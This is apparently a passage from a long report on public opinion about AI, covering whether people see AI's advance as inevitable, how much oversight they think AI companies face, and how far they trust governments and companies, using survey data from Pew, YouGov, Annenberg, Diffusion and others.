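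The poll would be weak evidence of public opinion even with a better headline, because the people who answered it read science news, came across the question and felt strongly enough to vote. Collecting ten times as many votes would not have removed that bias.

### The reasons people give

Interviews and open-ended questions can show why people think AI is beyond control, though not how many think so. Pew asked half of its 2025 sample an open-ended question about AI's risks, and 1,515 people who had rated those risks as high gave their main reason. Pew classified 17% of the answers as being about human control of AI, including 9% that described AI taking over and 8% that described a lack of control over it. Since 57% of adults rated the risks as high, the 8% amounts to about one adult in twenty. More people presumably hold that belief, because someone who gave job losses as their main reason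 may also have thought that nobody could prevent them.

A man in his sixties told Pew that society "will be too slow to regulate and control AI" because the technology would advance faster than people could foresee its effects. He didn't say that regulation was impossible. His objection was about pace, and it would be much weaker if lawmakers moved faster or AI advanced more slowly.

In April 2026, YouGov used an AI interviewer to hold 1,263 conversations in Britain, each with up to twelve questions. Participants volunteered, and YouGov says they don't represent the population. Each participant began by imagining what they would say to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies. Software and analysts then sorted the answers into 14 themes. Everyday usefulness was the most common, appearing in 53% of interviews. Employment came up in 31%, regulation and corporate power in 27%, and catastrophic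 risk in 26%.

None of the 14 themes is about inevitability. YouGov's commentary mentions it once, where an analyst suggests that learning new skills feels like something people can do "in the face of possibly inevitable change". The prompt may explain why no theme covers it, because people who imagine speaking to the heads of AI companies are addressing someone who could act, and so are likely to make demands. YouGov used the same prompt with more than 1,100 Americans, and it would have had the same effect on them.

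Some of the British interviewees treated the future as settled. One man, from the North West of England, foresaw "greed, war, market corruption and collapse in society" and expected it all to end in chaos. Another, in Scotland, was certain that many jobs would disappear, and he urged AI leaders to lobby for a universal basic income. He had given up on preventing the job losses but still wanted to influence what governments did afterwards. A survey with only a question about whether AI could be stopped would have recorded him as a fatalist and missed his call for a basic income.

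Other people think AI can't be stopped because it is already here. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* quotes people who avoid AI but feel that companies force it on them through search engines and other features they never asked for. "I have no option to not use it," wrote a Democrat under 35, citing Google's addition of AI to every search. People who avoid AI are more often older and Republican, but members of both parties made this complaint. Their experience resembles trying to opt out of data collection, and if Draper and Turow are right about privacy, AI features that users can't turn off should produce the same helplessness. Researchers could test this by asking whether people feel less powerless when a company adds an off switch.

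Neither YouGov's 14 themes nor Pew's categories of risk include rivalry between companies or countries, although one of the most common arguments against a pause is that a competitor would carry on regardless. Few people seem to think of this argument until someone else brings it up.

### Why people haven't made their peace with AI

Psychologists have found that people tend to like an outcome more once they think it will happen. Before the 2000 US presidential election, Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost gave people different estimates of George W. Bush's and Al Gore's chances. In their results, published in 2002, Republicans and Democrats both rated a candidate's victory as more desirable when it seemed more likely, even if they opposed that candidate. People without a strong preference between the parties didn't change their ratings. Kay and his colleagues explained the partisans' ratings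 as rationalisation, which makes it easier to live with an outcome one can't change.

Kristin Laurin found in 2018 that the effect grows once an expected event happens. She measured opinions just before and just after such events, including San Francisco's ban on plastic water bottles and Donald Trump's inauguration. People viewed them more favourably afterwards, although they had learned nothing important in the meantime.

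Surveys by Pew Research Center show that concern about AI has grown since 2021, whereas we would expect people to grow fonder of AI if they see its advance as settled.

One explanation is that people adjust to a change once it takes effect, as with a ban on bottles, but each new AI system brings the prospect of a stronger one. People may have accepted the AI they already use while dreading the AI that comes next. In Pew's 2025 survey, 73% were willing to let AI help with their daily tasks at least a little, and half were more concerned than excited about AI.

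Another explanation is that people have less choice about using AI than they had about using the internet. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, compared the two in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. In a 1999 Pew poll, when about 40% of Americans used the internet, 62% said they liked having access to so much information. Yam said people went online on purpose, while they often can't tell whether they are using AI. She also said that many of Pew's respondents mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and that such films had prepared them to fear AI, while there was no equivalent film about smartphones.

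Yam's comparison does not fit the psychological studies neatly. Laurin's subjects who opposed Trump did not choose his inauguration, yet they rationalised it, so a lack of choice can't by itself explain why people resist. The films or the threat to jobs may explain more of the resistance.

Rationalisation may also be happening, but too weakly to show in polls. Concern might have reached 60% without it, and a poll can't show what people would have thought if AI had seemed easier to stop. There is some evidence that worry has eased. In *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), a pollster writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says that the share of voters who feel worried by AI has fallen over three years to about four in ten, and that optimism is higher among the heaviest users, but doesn't give the earlier figures. Pew's measure of concern has stayed level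 since 2023, so it doesn't confirm the fall.

The simplest possibility is that many people don't regard AI's future as settled. Kay and Laurin's findings apply to events that people think are certain or nearly so. A forecast that companies will probably build superhuman AI one day, without many safeguards, is much less certain than an inauguration two days away.

### Whether AI's advance really is inevitable

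Most AI executives believe that AI's advance cannot be stopped. *An AI hate wave is here* (Axios, 2026) reports that executives at several leading companies called AI as inevitable as the rise of the internet and were surprised to hear how unpopular it is. Part of their case is hard to dispute. The knowledge of how to build a language model can't be erased, and many capable models are already on computers that no single government controls. A company that stops developing AI also can't make its competitors stop, so each has a reason to continue even if all of them would prefer a slower pace.

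Avriel Epps, a professor at the University of California, Riverside, accepts that the underlying technology is here to stay but denies that people must let it into every part of their lives or that it must replace them. Arun Bahl, who runs the AI company Aloe, told Axios that "some version of AI is inevitable" but that people can choose which version. Bahl markets his own models as trustworthy, so his business benefits if customers believe they have a choice.

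The two sides therefore disagree less about whether AI will exist than about how fast it will improve and how widely people will have to use it. Someone who says "AI can't be stopped" may mean only that chatbots will still exist in ten years. A listener may think she means that no law could delay the next generation of models, which is a much stronger claim and doesn't follow from the first.

Governments have restrained technologies before. Many countries forbid human cloning, and Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023. Those who think AI is different can reply that cloning never seemed likely to give anyone a decisive economic or military advantage, and that other countries went on building reactors. The German example shows that a country can give up a valuable technology, but also that others won't necessarily follow.

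Critics also argue that AI companies benefit from the belief that AI is inevitable, because people who hold it see opposing AI as pointless and refusing to buy it as backward. Draper and Turow's theory suggests that the companies needn't be encouraging this belief deliberately, and the surprise of the executives whom Axios interviewed suggests that they believe what they say. The belief could be true even if the companies benefit from it. Campaigners for a pause benefit from the opposite belief, because people are unlikely to donate to a cause they think is lost.

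The belief can also be self-fulfilling, since legislators who consider restraint hopeless won't attempt it, and AI will then advance as they predicted. Evidence from places where people have attempted it is therefore more useful than forecasts. Axios reports that opposition and other obstacles led to the cancellation of a record number of American data centres in the first quarter of 2026, as counted by the research service Heatmap Pro. Analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley called public pushback "a binding constraint" on construction. AI companies train and run their models in data centres, so local opposition can slow the companies down, or at least raise their costs. However, a company that loses a site in one county can often build in another.

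## How much oversight people think technology companies face

*Perceived oversight* is how much supervision people think technology companies are under, which may differ from what the law provides. Residents who block a data centre can see the result, but a law that makes an AI company publish a safety plan has no such visible effect on people's lives, and many people don't know that such laws exist. Overestimating or underestimating oversight could discourage people from acting. Someone who assumes that officials already inspect AI models may see no need to campaign for inspections, and someone who thinks the companies answer to nobody may expect a campaign to fail.

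Pollsters usually ask whether the rules are strict enough, but not which rules respondents think exist. Someone who has read California's statute on AI and someone who has never heard of any AI law can both call the rules too weak. Learning about the statute might change the second person's mind, but the first already knows about it.

### Knowledge of the rules

*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, found that 83% of people surveyed were not aware of any law, regulation or government policy that applied to AI in their own country. The survey covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Awareness ranged from 5% in the Czech Republic to 49% in China. Among advanced economies, it was highest in Norway (32%), followed by Estonia, Latvia, Singapore and Switzerland (24% each), and below 17% in all the others,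 including the United States and Britain. KPMG sells advice on governing AI, so it has an interest in showing that the public wants safeguards, but it has little to gain from exaggerating how few people know the law.

People can know that a law exists without knowing what it requires, so presumably fewer than 17% could describe one. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) asked public-sector workers in several countries a harder question, whether they knew of particular guidelines. Only 8% of the British workers knew of the UK government's framework for generative AI, a share the study describes as relatively high. Nurses and teachers have little reason to read a document written for government departments, but the general public has even less.

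The study found relatively high awareness of three international documents, including one called "AI for Health". Some respondents may have claimed to recognise it because the name sounds familiar. Researchers can check for this by adding an invented guideline to the list and counting how many people say they know it.

People also can't judge the supervision of systems they have never heard of. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed a probability sample of 3,513 UK residents in late 2024 for *How do people feel about AI?*. Of these, 93% had heard of driverless cars and 90% of facial recognition in policing, but only 24% had heard of AI that assesses whether someone is likely to repay a loan, and 18% of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits.

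### Confidence in rules that people can't name

The Melbourne researchers also asked respondents whether they agreed with four statements: that AI is adequately regulated, that current law helps ensure its use is safe, that governance processes are sufficient to protect against problems, and that there are "enough safeguards to make me feel comfortable". On average, 43% agreed, 38% disagreed and 19% were neutral.

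Many people who thought the rules sufficient didn't know of any. Overall, 43% thought the rules sufficient and 83% knew of none, so at least 26% must have been in both groups (43 + 83 − 100). That is about three in five of those who thought the rules sufficient. In the Czech Republic, 36% thought the rules sufficient, and at least 31% both thought so and knew of none.

Some of these people may have been thinking of general laws on fraud, data protection or product safety, which also apply to AI. Others probably assumed that somebody checks AI, as somebody checks medicines and aircraft. All four statements are favorable to the rules, so respondents who tend to agree with any statement will have raised the total. The study can't separate these groups, but those who assumed that somebody checks AI are the most likely to be falsely reassured.

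People in emerging economies were more satisfied with the rules than people in advanced ones (55% against 37%). In the United States 29% were satisfied, and in Britain 33%. Satisfaction was between 47% and 52% in the five advanced economies with the most awareness of AI rules, well above the average for advanced economies. People may think better of the rules once they hear about them, or people in well-run countries may both hear more about their laws and trust them more. Awareness can't be the whole explanation, because 50% of Lithuanians were satisfied although fewer than 17% knew of any rule.

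New laws don't quickly change this impression either. In the 17 countries surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the average rating of the rules did not change. In Germany, the share of people satisfied with the rules fell from 41% to 31%, although the European Union adopted its AI Act in the meantime. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) summarises other research that found limited public knowledge of the Act. It adds that some people support legal limits in principle but find the present ones inadequate, while others find them excessive.

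### How many Americans think government has done too little

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 adult US citizens in February and March 2026. When asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, 65% said too little.

| Group | Too little | About right | Too much | Not sure |
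|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 65% | 26% | 8% | 1% |
| Democrats | 77% | 14% | 9% | 1% |
| Independents | 72% | 18% | 10% | 0% |
| Republicans | 53% | 39% | 7% | 1% |

Republicans may have been more satisfied because their party held the White House, but the parties are less divided on AI regulation than on other subjects. When Annenberg researchers asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better or worse than Donald Trump, 24% said "about the same" on AI regulation, the highest share for any of the eight. Many people apparently don't credit or blame either party for the current rules.

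Many people who do not fear AI also want more regulation. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 83% of those who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country said the government had done too little, as did 57% of those who expected equal amounts of good and harm. Of those who expected a very positive effect, 43% said "too little" and 53% said "about the right amount". That last group had only 84 people and a margin of error of about 14 points, so its opinion could easily be split the other way.

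The Melbourne study supports the Annenberg result. It found that 29% of Americans thought the safeguards were sufficient, close to the 26% who told Annenberg that the government had done about the right amount, even though the surveys were more than a year apart and asked different questions.

Annenberg didn't ask whether people who answered "too little" thought the government had done nothing or had done something but not enough. The 65% figure therefore shows that most Americans are dissatisfied with the government's efforts, but not how much oversight they think companies face.

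### The British figures

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post by a technology entrepreneur on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that 89% of Britons want an independent regulator that can enforce its rules and 15% think AI is regulated enough at present. Campaigners for regulation in Britain often quote these two figures together.

The Ada Lovelace Institute polled 1,928 UK adults in late 2025. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025), an article by one of the institute's associate directors, reports that 89% said it was important that AI is regulated independently, and that 89% wanted government or regulators to have the power to halt the use of harmful tools. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* combines these results, describing 89% support for a regulator "equipped with enforcement powers". At least 78% must have given both answers,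 so this is a fair summary, though the figure may be up to 11 points too high.

The 15% is harder to trace because neither Parker nor CIR Magazine mentions it and the forum post gives no source. It may come from the same poll, since the post places it between the 89% and another of the poll's results, that 84% worry about the government putting the technology sector ahead of the public. Without the question and the other answers, it's unclear whether the remaining 85% thought there was too little regulation or many of them weren't sure.

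The Melbourne study's figures are a year older but more reliable. It found that 33% of British respondents thought the safeguards were sufficient, 50% disagreed and 17% were neutral. Satisfied people are a minority in both sets of figures, but 15% would mean that Britons are much more dissatisfied than Americans, while the Melbourne figures suggest they are slightly less dissatisfied.

In *UK Compass*, a 2026 British study that used a survey and focus groups, 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and only 10% were confident in voluntary industry guidelines. The second result is more relevant to perceived oversight, because people who think companies are supervised mainly by their own promises, and don't believe those promises, will think companies are hardly supervised at all.

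### Who gets the blame

People who want more regulation of AI don't necessarily want it for the companies that develop AI. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a mindset it calls "Bad actors, not rigged systems". People with this mindset see technology as objective and meant to improve their lives. When AI does harm, they treat the harm as an exception and blame the person who used it, so the obvious remedy is to catch that person. FrameWorks concludes that they tend to underestimate the need for government to regulate the industry.

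Suppose a man loses his savings to a caller who used AI to imitate his granddaughter's voice. He may want the police to find the caller and never wonder whether the company that sold the software should have checked who was buying it. If a pollster asks him about AI regulation, he will probably say there is too little, but a law that satisfied him might not change the pace of AI development.

Other surveys fit this explanation. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2024 survey, the AI harms people most often reported encountering were false information (61%), financial fraud (58%) and deepfakes (58%), all of which usually involve somebody misusing a tool. In the Melbourne study, 88% wanted laws to prevent the spread of AI-generated misinformation, compared with 70% who thought AI regulation was needed.

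However, people do blame companies when a question mentions them. Parker reports that 51% of Britons don't trust large technology companies to act in the public interest. In the Melbourne study, 86% wanted news and social media companies to check facts more strictly, which would make businesses responsible as well as whoever made the false story. FrameWorks says that people hold several ways of thinking at once, some of them in conflict, and it gives no percentage for this one. It also wants the public to see AI as a social justice issue that requires policy changes, and when it says that people "underestimate" the need for regulation, it assumes that the need is large.

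### Whether beliefs about oversight discourage action

There is some evidence that people who think AI is well supervised are content to leave it alone. In the Melbourne study, the belief that safeguards are adequate correlated with trust in AI (0.67), acceptance of it (0.64) and use of it (0.45). In the researchers' statistical model of what leads people to trust AI, the strongest influence by far was a combination of perceived safeguards and confidence in the organisations that use AI.

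The link is probably weaker than these numbers suggest. One of the four statements about safeguards was that there are enough "to make me feel comfortable", which comes close to asking whether people trust AI, so the two measures would correlate anyway. The researchers also collected all the answers at one time, so the data can't show whether faith in the rules produces trust or whether people who like AI assume the rules are fine. The study measured trust and use but not political action, such as writing to a legislator or joining a campaign.

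It is harder to find evidence that people give up because they think nobody supervises AI. Parker reports that the groups who expect AI to harm them most, such as older people and those without higher education, also feel least able to shape how it is governed. But in *UK Compass*, people who favoured regulation were more likely to vote and be politically active than those who didn't. If dissatisfaction with the rules made people withdraw from politics, the opposite would be more likely. The result doesn't show that dissatisfaction makes people more active either, because politically active people may have firmer opinions about regulation of every kind.

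Correcting people's beliefs about oversight could have unwelcome effects for campaigners on either side. People who learn about laws they hadn't heard of might conclude that the problem is being dealt with, but if they also learn how little those laws require, they might become angry, or resigned, as better-informed people tended to be in the 2015 privacy survey. A survey experiment could test this by describing the current law to a random half of respondents and then asking everyone whether they would sign a petition.

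### What the law requires

By December 2026 there was more law on AI than most people realised, but less than many wanted. The three state laws in the table apply to *frontier developers*, the companies that build the most capable AI models. The details below of the New York and California laws come from *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in the trade publication The Paypers, and those of the Illinois law from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The federal framework comes from a June 2026 executive order. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by the legal site Lawfare, analyses the order.

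| Measure | What it requires | When it starts |
|---|---|---|
| US federal framework | Nothing compulsory; companies may give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release | Ordered in June 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers must publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
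| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits of large frontier developers | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Bans some uses, sets duties for makers of general-purpose models and requires checks on "high-risk" systems before sale | Bans since February 2025, general-purpose models since August 2025; lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules, originally due in August 2026 |

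Europeans underestimated how much law existed. The AI Act had been in force since August 2024 when the Melbourne researchers began their fieldwork, and it covered the Czech Republic, where 95% of people knew of no rule. But the Act's first bans took effect only after the fieldwork ended, so Czechs who thought no AI law constrained companies at the time were nearly right. The Act's postponed rules for high-risk AI cover systems that decide on loans or welfare benefits, and at least three-quarters of the British public had never heard of such systems.

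The United States had no comparable law at the time of the Melbourne survey. The state laws in the table all came later, so the survey can't show whether Americans know about them. By the time of the Annenberg survey, SB 53 was in force, but the federal government was working to remove state rules of this kind. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made federal funding conditional on states dropping them. The 65% who said that "the government" had done too little may have meant the federal government, their own state's government, or both.

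People overestimate the law if they think regulators must approve a powerful AI model before its release, as they do a new medicine. According to the forum post, the state laws don't require an independent evaluation before release. The closest thing will be the audits in Illinois, which don't start until 2028. Britain doesn't require such approval either. Parker writes that the Labour government won office promising binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models but had not proposed a bill eighteen months later. Its technology secretary has since ruled out a single comprehensive bill. Britons who say there isn't enough regulation of AI developers are therefore right that very little exists, whether or not there should be more.

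People can also underestimate the US government's power over AI companies, for example by reading only the statutes. The June 2026 order disclaims any licensing requirement, but in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI limited the release of a new model at the government's request. The Lawfare analysis calls this a licensing system in practice.

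Nobody can say whether Americans on the whole overestimate or underestimate how much the government supervises AI companies, because pollsters ask whether companies *should* have to test models or get approval before releasing them, and seldom whether people think they already do. In Parker's poll, for example, 82% of Britons supported mandatory safety testing, but that figure includes both people who think it would be new and people who think it already exists. A pollster could separate the two groups by first asking whether a company needs the government's permission to release a new model, with "not sure" as an option. In the United States, "not sure" would be a reasonable answer. The Information reported in November 2026, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the administration would not disclose how its arrangements with the companies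 work.

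## Confidence in governments, companies and one's own influence

A government might be able to restrain AI companies but choose not to, or it might try and fail. Few surveys ask about both possibilities. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed one that did, a 2023 survey of 1,099 US adults. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents' trust in governments averaged 3.1, below the midpoint of 4, but their agreement that governments have the power to enforce regulations on AI development averaged 4.8. Answers to a simpler question, whether governments have the power to regulate AI, also averaged 4.8, with "no" counted as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7.

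On average, respondents thought that governments could regulate AI but didn't trust them much. People's tendency to agree with survey statements may have inflated both measures of power. The survey took place only months after ChatGPT's release, and people have seen much more of AI and its politics since.

### Governments

Pew's question about confidence in the US government "to regulate AI effectively" covers both its ability and its willingness to do so. Gottfried and colleagues report that 67% had little or no confidence in February 2026, up from 62% in 2024. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows larger changes within each party, with skepticism rising among Democrats and falling among Republicans. Pew counts independents with the party they lean towards.

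| Share with little or no confidence in | Group | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI effectively | All adults | 62% | 67% |
| | Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| | Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | All adults | 59% | 59% |
| | Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| | Democrats | 59% | 65% |

Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president during the 2024 survey, and Donald Trump, a Republican, was president by the 2026 one. Many respondents were apparently judging the party in power rather than the state's capacity, such as its legal powers and technical staff. If they had been judging capacity, confidence would probably have moved in the same direction among supporters of both parties.

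A rough calculation separates the effect of losing the White House from any general loss of confidence. Suppose that a general loss of confidence raised doubt by *t* points in both parties, and that having the other party in power adds *p* points. Democrats' doubt rose by 20 points and Republicans' fell by 9, so

$$t + p = 20, \qquad t - p = -9$$

which gives *t* = 5.5 and *p* = 14.5. The estimate assumes that losing the presidency affects both parties equally, and two surveys can't confirm that. Still, it suggests that a change of president shifts a party's doubt by about 15 points. Most of the doubt remains when a party's own side governs: 54% of Democrats lacked confidence under Biden, and 61% of Republicans did under Trump.

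Partisans may also have been reacting to policy, not just to the president's party. The Trump administration has tried to remove state AI laws, which would give Democrats who want strict rules a reason to lose confidence, while Republicans who want light rules might consider the same policy effective regulation.

In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey comparing Trump with Kamala Harris, his 2024 opponent, 73% of Democrats but only 8% of Republicans thought she would have done better on AI regulation. That 65-point gap was the smallest among the survey's eight issues, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. Most people in both parties think it matters who governs, though slightly less for AI than for older issues.

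British voters are at least as doubtful. The *UK Compass* study, in which 85% wanted stronger AI laws, comes from Diffusion, a research group that also advises politicians and campaigners on how to argue for such laws. For the study, YouGov surveyed 2,911 UK adults in late 2025, and Diffusion held five focus groups in April 2026. According to Diffusion's *What the UK public thinks about AI*, 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI, including 48% who trusted it "not at all", while 18% had some trust. Diffusion compares this with a separate poll in which 59% distrusted the government in general. People may therefore trust the government less on AI than on other subjects, although the two polls asked different questions.

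Diffusion also argues that distrust decides how people who are anxious about AI vote, with those who think the government could still act moving to the Greens and those who have given up on the system moving to Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. Its own figures fit this poorly. Scotland had the largest swing to Reform (21 points), but 51% of Scots said they had no trust at all in the government on AI, compared with 64% of people in the East Midlands, where the swing was 11 points. Diffusion also sorted respondents into six groups by their attitudes to AI. In the least trusting group, where 3% trusted the government to control AI, 28% intended to vote Green and 25% Reform. Immigration or the cost of living may explain these votes better than AI does.

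### Companies and experts

Americans have about as little confidence in AI companies as in the government. In both 2024 and 2026, 59% of those Pew surveyed doubted that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers in 2024 but were 12 points apart by 2026, perhaps because Democrats had come to associate the companies with the Trump administration.

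By Pew's figures, fewer people doubt companies (59%) than doubt the government (67%), while in another large survey companies came last. Anthropic (2026) asked Americans which institutions they trusted to make decisions about how to develop and use AI:

- Independent experts: 43%
- Federal government: 20%
- International bodies: 20%
- State and local government: 19%
- AI companies: 15%

Pew asked whether companies would do their job responsibly and whether the government would do its job effectively, while Anthropic asked who should make the decisions. A person can think that engineers at an AI company are more competent than federal regulators and still not want the company to decide what is safe.

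Anthropic is an AI company and competes with the other firms its respondents were judging. It had little to gain from publishing that only 15% trust companies like itself, which makes that result more believable. But Anthropic also proposes mandatory independent testing of the most powerful models and government authority to block dangerous ones, so it benefits from evidence that the public wants outside oversight. YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Because they came from YouGov's opt-in panel, the true error is probably larger than Anthropic's stated margin of 0.6 points.

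The 43% figure for independent experts is short of a majority, and respondents could imagine whichever experts they liked. In Diffusion's focus groups, nobody could name a person they trusted on AI. "There's no Brian Cox for AI," one participant said, referring to the physicist and television presenter. Experts also can't make a company do anything unless a government gives them the authority, so people can trust them without believing that they will restrain AI.

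People who trusted AI companies more tended to be less supportive of slowing AI development, with a correlation of −0.41 in the survey that Bullock and colleagues analysed. Anthropic found a similar pattern among the roughly 6% of people who used AI every day both at work and at home. They trusted every institution more than the public did, including AI companies, and were much less inclined to say that development should slow or stop. But they apparently did not object to oversight, since 74% of them wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71% of the public.

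### Whether ordinary people think they count

Pollsters seldom ask people whether they have any say in how AI develops. Pew found that 57% of Americans feel they have little or no control over AI, but its question was about AI's use in their own lives. The Quinnipiac University Poll came closer in March 2026 by asking whether the people and organisations leading AI development represent the respondent's interests. Only 5% said yes, 47% said no, and 46% said they didn't know enough to say.

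The answers varied with how much people thought they knew about AI. Among those who claimed to know a great deal, 64% said that AI's leaders don't represent them, compared with 29% of those who claimed to know hardly anything. The gap seems to exist because people who say they know more are more likely to have an opinion, not because their opinions are more negative. In the second group, 69% said they didn't know enough to judge. Among people who gave an opinion, 88% of the most knowledgeable and 97% of the least knowledgeable felt unrepresented.

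When Diffusion asked people in Britain who would gain from AI, 68% said mainly the wealthiest households and corporations, while 10% said the working or middle class. "It's for those people up there, it's not for us," said Diane, a former teacher in Lancashire. (Diffusion changed participants' names.) Part of this pessimism has little to do with AI, since 62% of the same people thought success in Britain depends more on being given opportunities than on hard work. Diffusion's *The UK wants AI built for us, not over us*, a shorter summary of the project, collects messages participants wanted to send to the prime minister. Gary, who works in healthcare, asked, "Who are you listening to, the lobbyists or the punters?"

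A survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public views on AI governance, suggests that the feeling that one's opinion doesn't count extends well beyond AI. For the ninth round of its Global Dialogues, the project asked 1,103 people in 69 countries about decisions in their communities. Nearly half (48.7%) said that one of the main things stopping them from having a say was that their view wouldn't change anything. In the setting that mattered most to them, 45.8% felt their opinion counted "a little" or "not at all".

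CIP warns that its participants don't represent the world's population. They came from Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in studies, and 67% were under 35. The questions were also about matters such as local services and taxes, where one person has far more influence than over an AI laboratory. The same people would probably have felt even less influential if asked about AI development.

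Few of the respondents wanted to hand the decisions over, however. Only 8.4% would most like another person to make community decisions on their behalf, and 3.7% an AI. Yet 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives. Most of those who agreed evidently still want to decide for themselves. In addition, 77.2% thought that a personal report from an AI, explaining what a community decision would mean for their household, would make them more likely to take part. People often say in surveys that they will do more than they actually do, but the answer suggests that some of those who don't take part lack information as well as hope.

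Diffusion tried to measure hope directly, by sorting its 48 focus-group participants according to whether they thought institutions could still act on AI:

- 13 were "activated", meaning that they thought action was possible and worth demanding.
- 9 were "resigned", because they thought it was too late or that the system was captured.
- 26 were mixed, and expressed both views during the session.

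More than half of the participants would have been hard to classify with a yes-or-no question. Stephen, a retired man in the West Midlands, expressed both confidence and doubt in one sentence: "Collectively we have power, but the 1% control the 99%." In Bandura's terms, he has some collective efficacy but expects the 1% to win.

Diffusion traced 282 chains of reasoning through the transcripts, each running from something a participant mentioned to the value they thought was at stake. Participants who talked about machines outrunning humanity tended to be resigned, while those who talked about the rich and powerful, or about industry writing its own rules, tended to be activated. A plausible reason is that people can make demands of a company or a minister but not of a machine.

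The evidence for this is thin, though. Daniel Stone, who led the research, judged both what participants were talking about and how hopeful they were, with an AI model as a cross-check. The five groups also left out two of Diffusion's six types, including the largest, which is older and less engaged and makes up 24% of the public. The 19% who were resigned therefore shouldn't be read as a national figure.

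Distrust doesn't seem to make people passive. In the group where only 3% trusted the government to control AI, 57% had signed a petition in the past year and about a quarter had contacted their member of parliament. In the most trusting group, where 41% trusted the government to control AI, 45% had taken no political action. The petitions weren't necessarily about AI, and the distrustful group was also much more worried, which may be why it was more active. Still, these people evidently hadn't concluded that complaining to a government they distrust is pointless.

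### Wanting rules from a government one distrusts

In Britain, 85% wanted stronger AI laws and 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI, so at least 65% held both views (85 + 80 − 100). In Anthropic's survey, 71% of Americans wanted the government involved and 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about AI, so at least 51% wanted it involved but did not trust it to make those decisions.

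People can doubt that the government would regulate AI effectively and still want it to try. Someone who thinks a new AI law has only a one-in-five chance of working should still want it if the harm it might prevent is more than five times as great as the law's cost. Low confidence in the government lowers the value of a law, but people who expect serious harm from AI will still want one.

Other data suggest that worry about AI matters more to support for regulation than trust in government does. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, which covers 14,239 people in seven countries, found no significant relationship between trust in government and support for AI regulation, while people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive. In Bullock and colleagues' American survey, however, people who trusted governments more were less likely to support slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28), largely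 because they also tended to trust AI companies and AI itself. When the researchers held those other kinds of trust, demographics and perceived risk constant, an increase of one standard deviation in trust in government went with an increase of 0.16 standard deviations in support for slowing AI, compared with 0.49 for perceived risk. Their measure of trust in government included the two questions about its power to regulate, so part of the link may only reflect that people support regulation more when they think it is possible.

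People may distrust the government but distrust the alternatives more. *Regulation and Distrust*, a 2010 international study by Aghion, Algan and colleagues, found that people in low-trust countries want more government intervention even when they know that their government is corrupt. In the study's model, people who can't trust businesses not to pollute or cheat vote for rules to keep such businesses out, even though the officials who apply the rules may demand bribes. Across the countries studied, distrust explained about a third of the variation in how many steps it takes to open a business legally. The relationship didn't hold among poor countries, and rules for opening a business are very different from AI regulation.

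People do express similar reasoning about AI. One American told YouGov's AI interviewer that AI needs strict government and global watchdogs because "I do not trust [the companies] to make decisions not influenced by profits." Chioma, a policy researcher in one of Diffusion's focus groups, said that only government can make rules, so "we have to demand that government become capable of making the rules".

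How strongly people prefer government to companies depends on what the companies would be doing. Diffusion asked respondents to choose between trusting AI companies to manage safety voluntarily and giving the government powers to investigate, audit and halt risky systems. Respondents preferred the government powers by 78% to 10%. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* showed people pairs of proposed regulations that varied in who would write them, whether they aimed at safety or innovation, and whether they were national or international. People chose proposals from government authorities only about 3 points more often than proposals from technology firms, but they preferred safety over innovation by about 12 points. Every option in that experiment was a regulation, whereas the companies' option in Diffusion's question had no binding rules. People apparently care more about having rules that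 protect them than about who drafts the rules.

Public distrust of government on AI is only partly distrust of the politicians now in office. Pew found that confidence depends on which party holds the White House, but more than half of each party lacked confidence even with its own president in charge. People who distrusted only the current leaders could reasonably want a law that the next government would enforce better, but new leaders would leave most of the doubt in place. Voters also don't agree on who the better leaders would be. In an April 2026 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, 51% thought the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error.

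Britons have reason to doubt both of their traditional governing parties on AI. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. The last Conservative government proposed giving it a basis in law, and Labour promised the same in 2024, but according to Diffusion neither party has passed the legislation.

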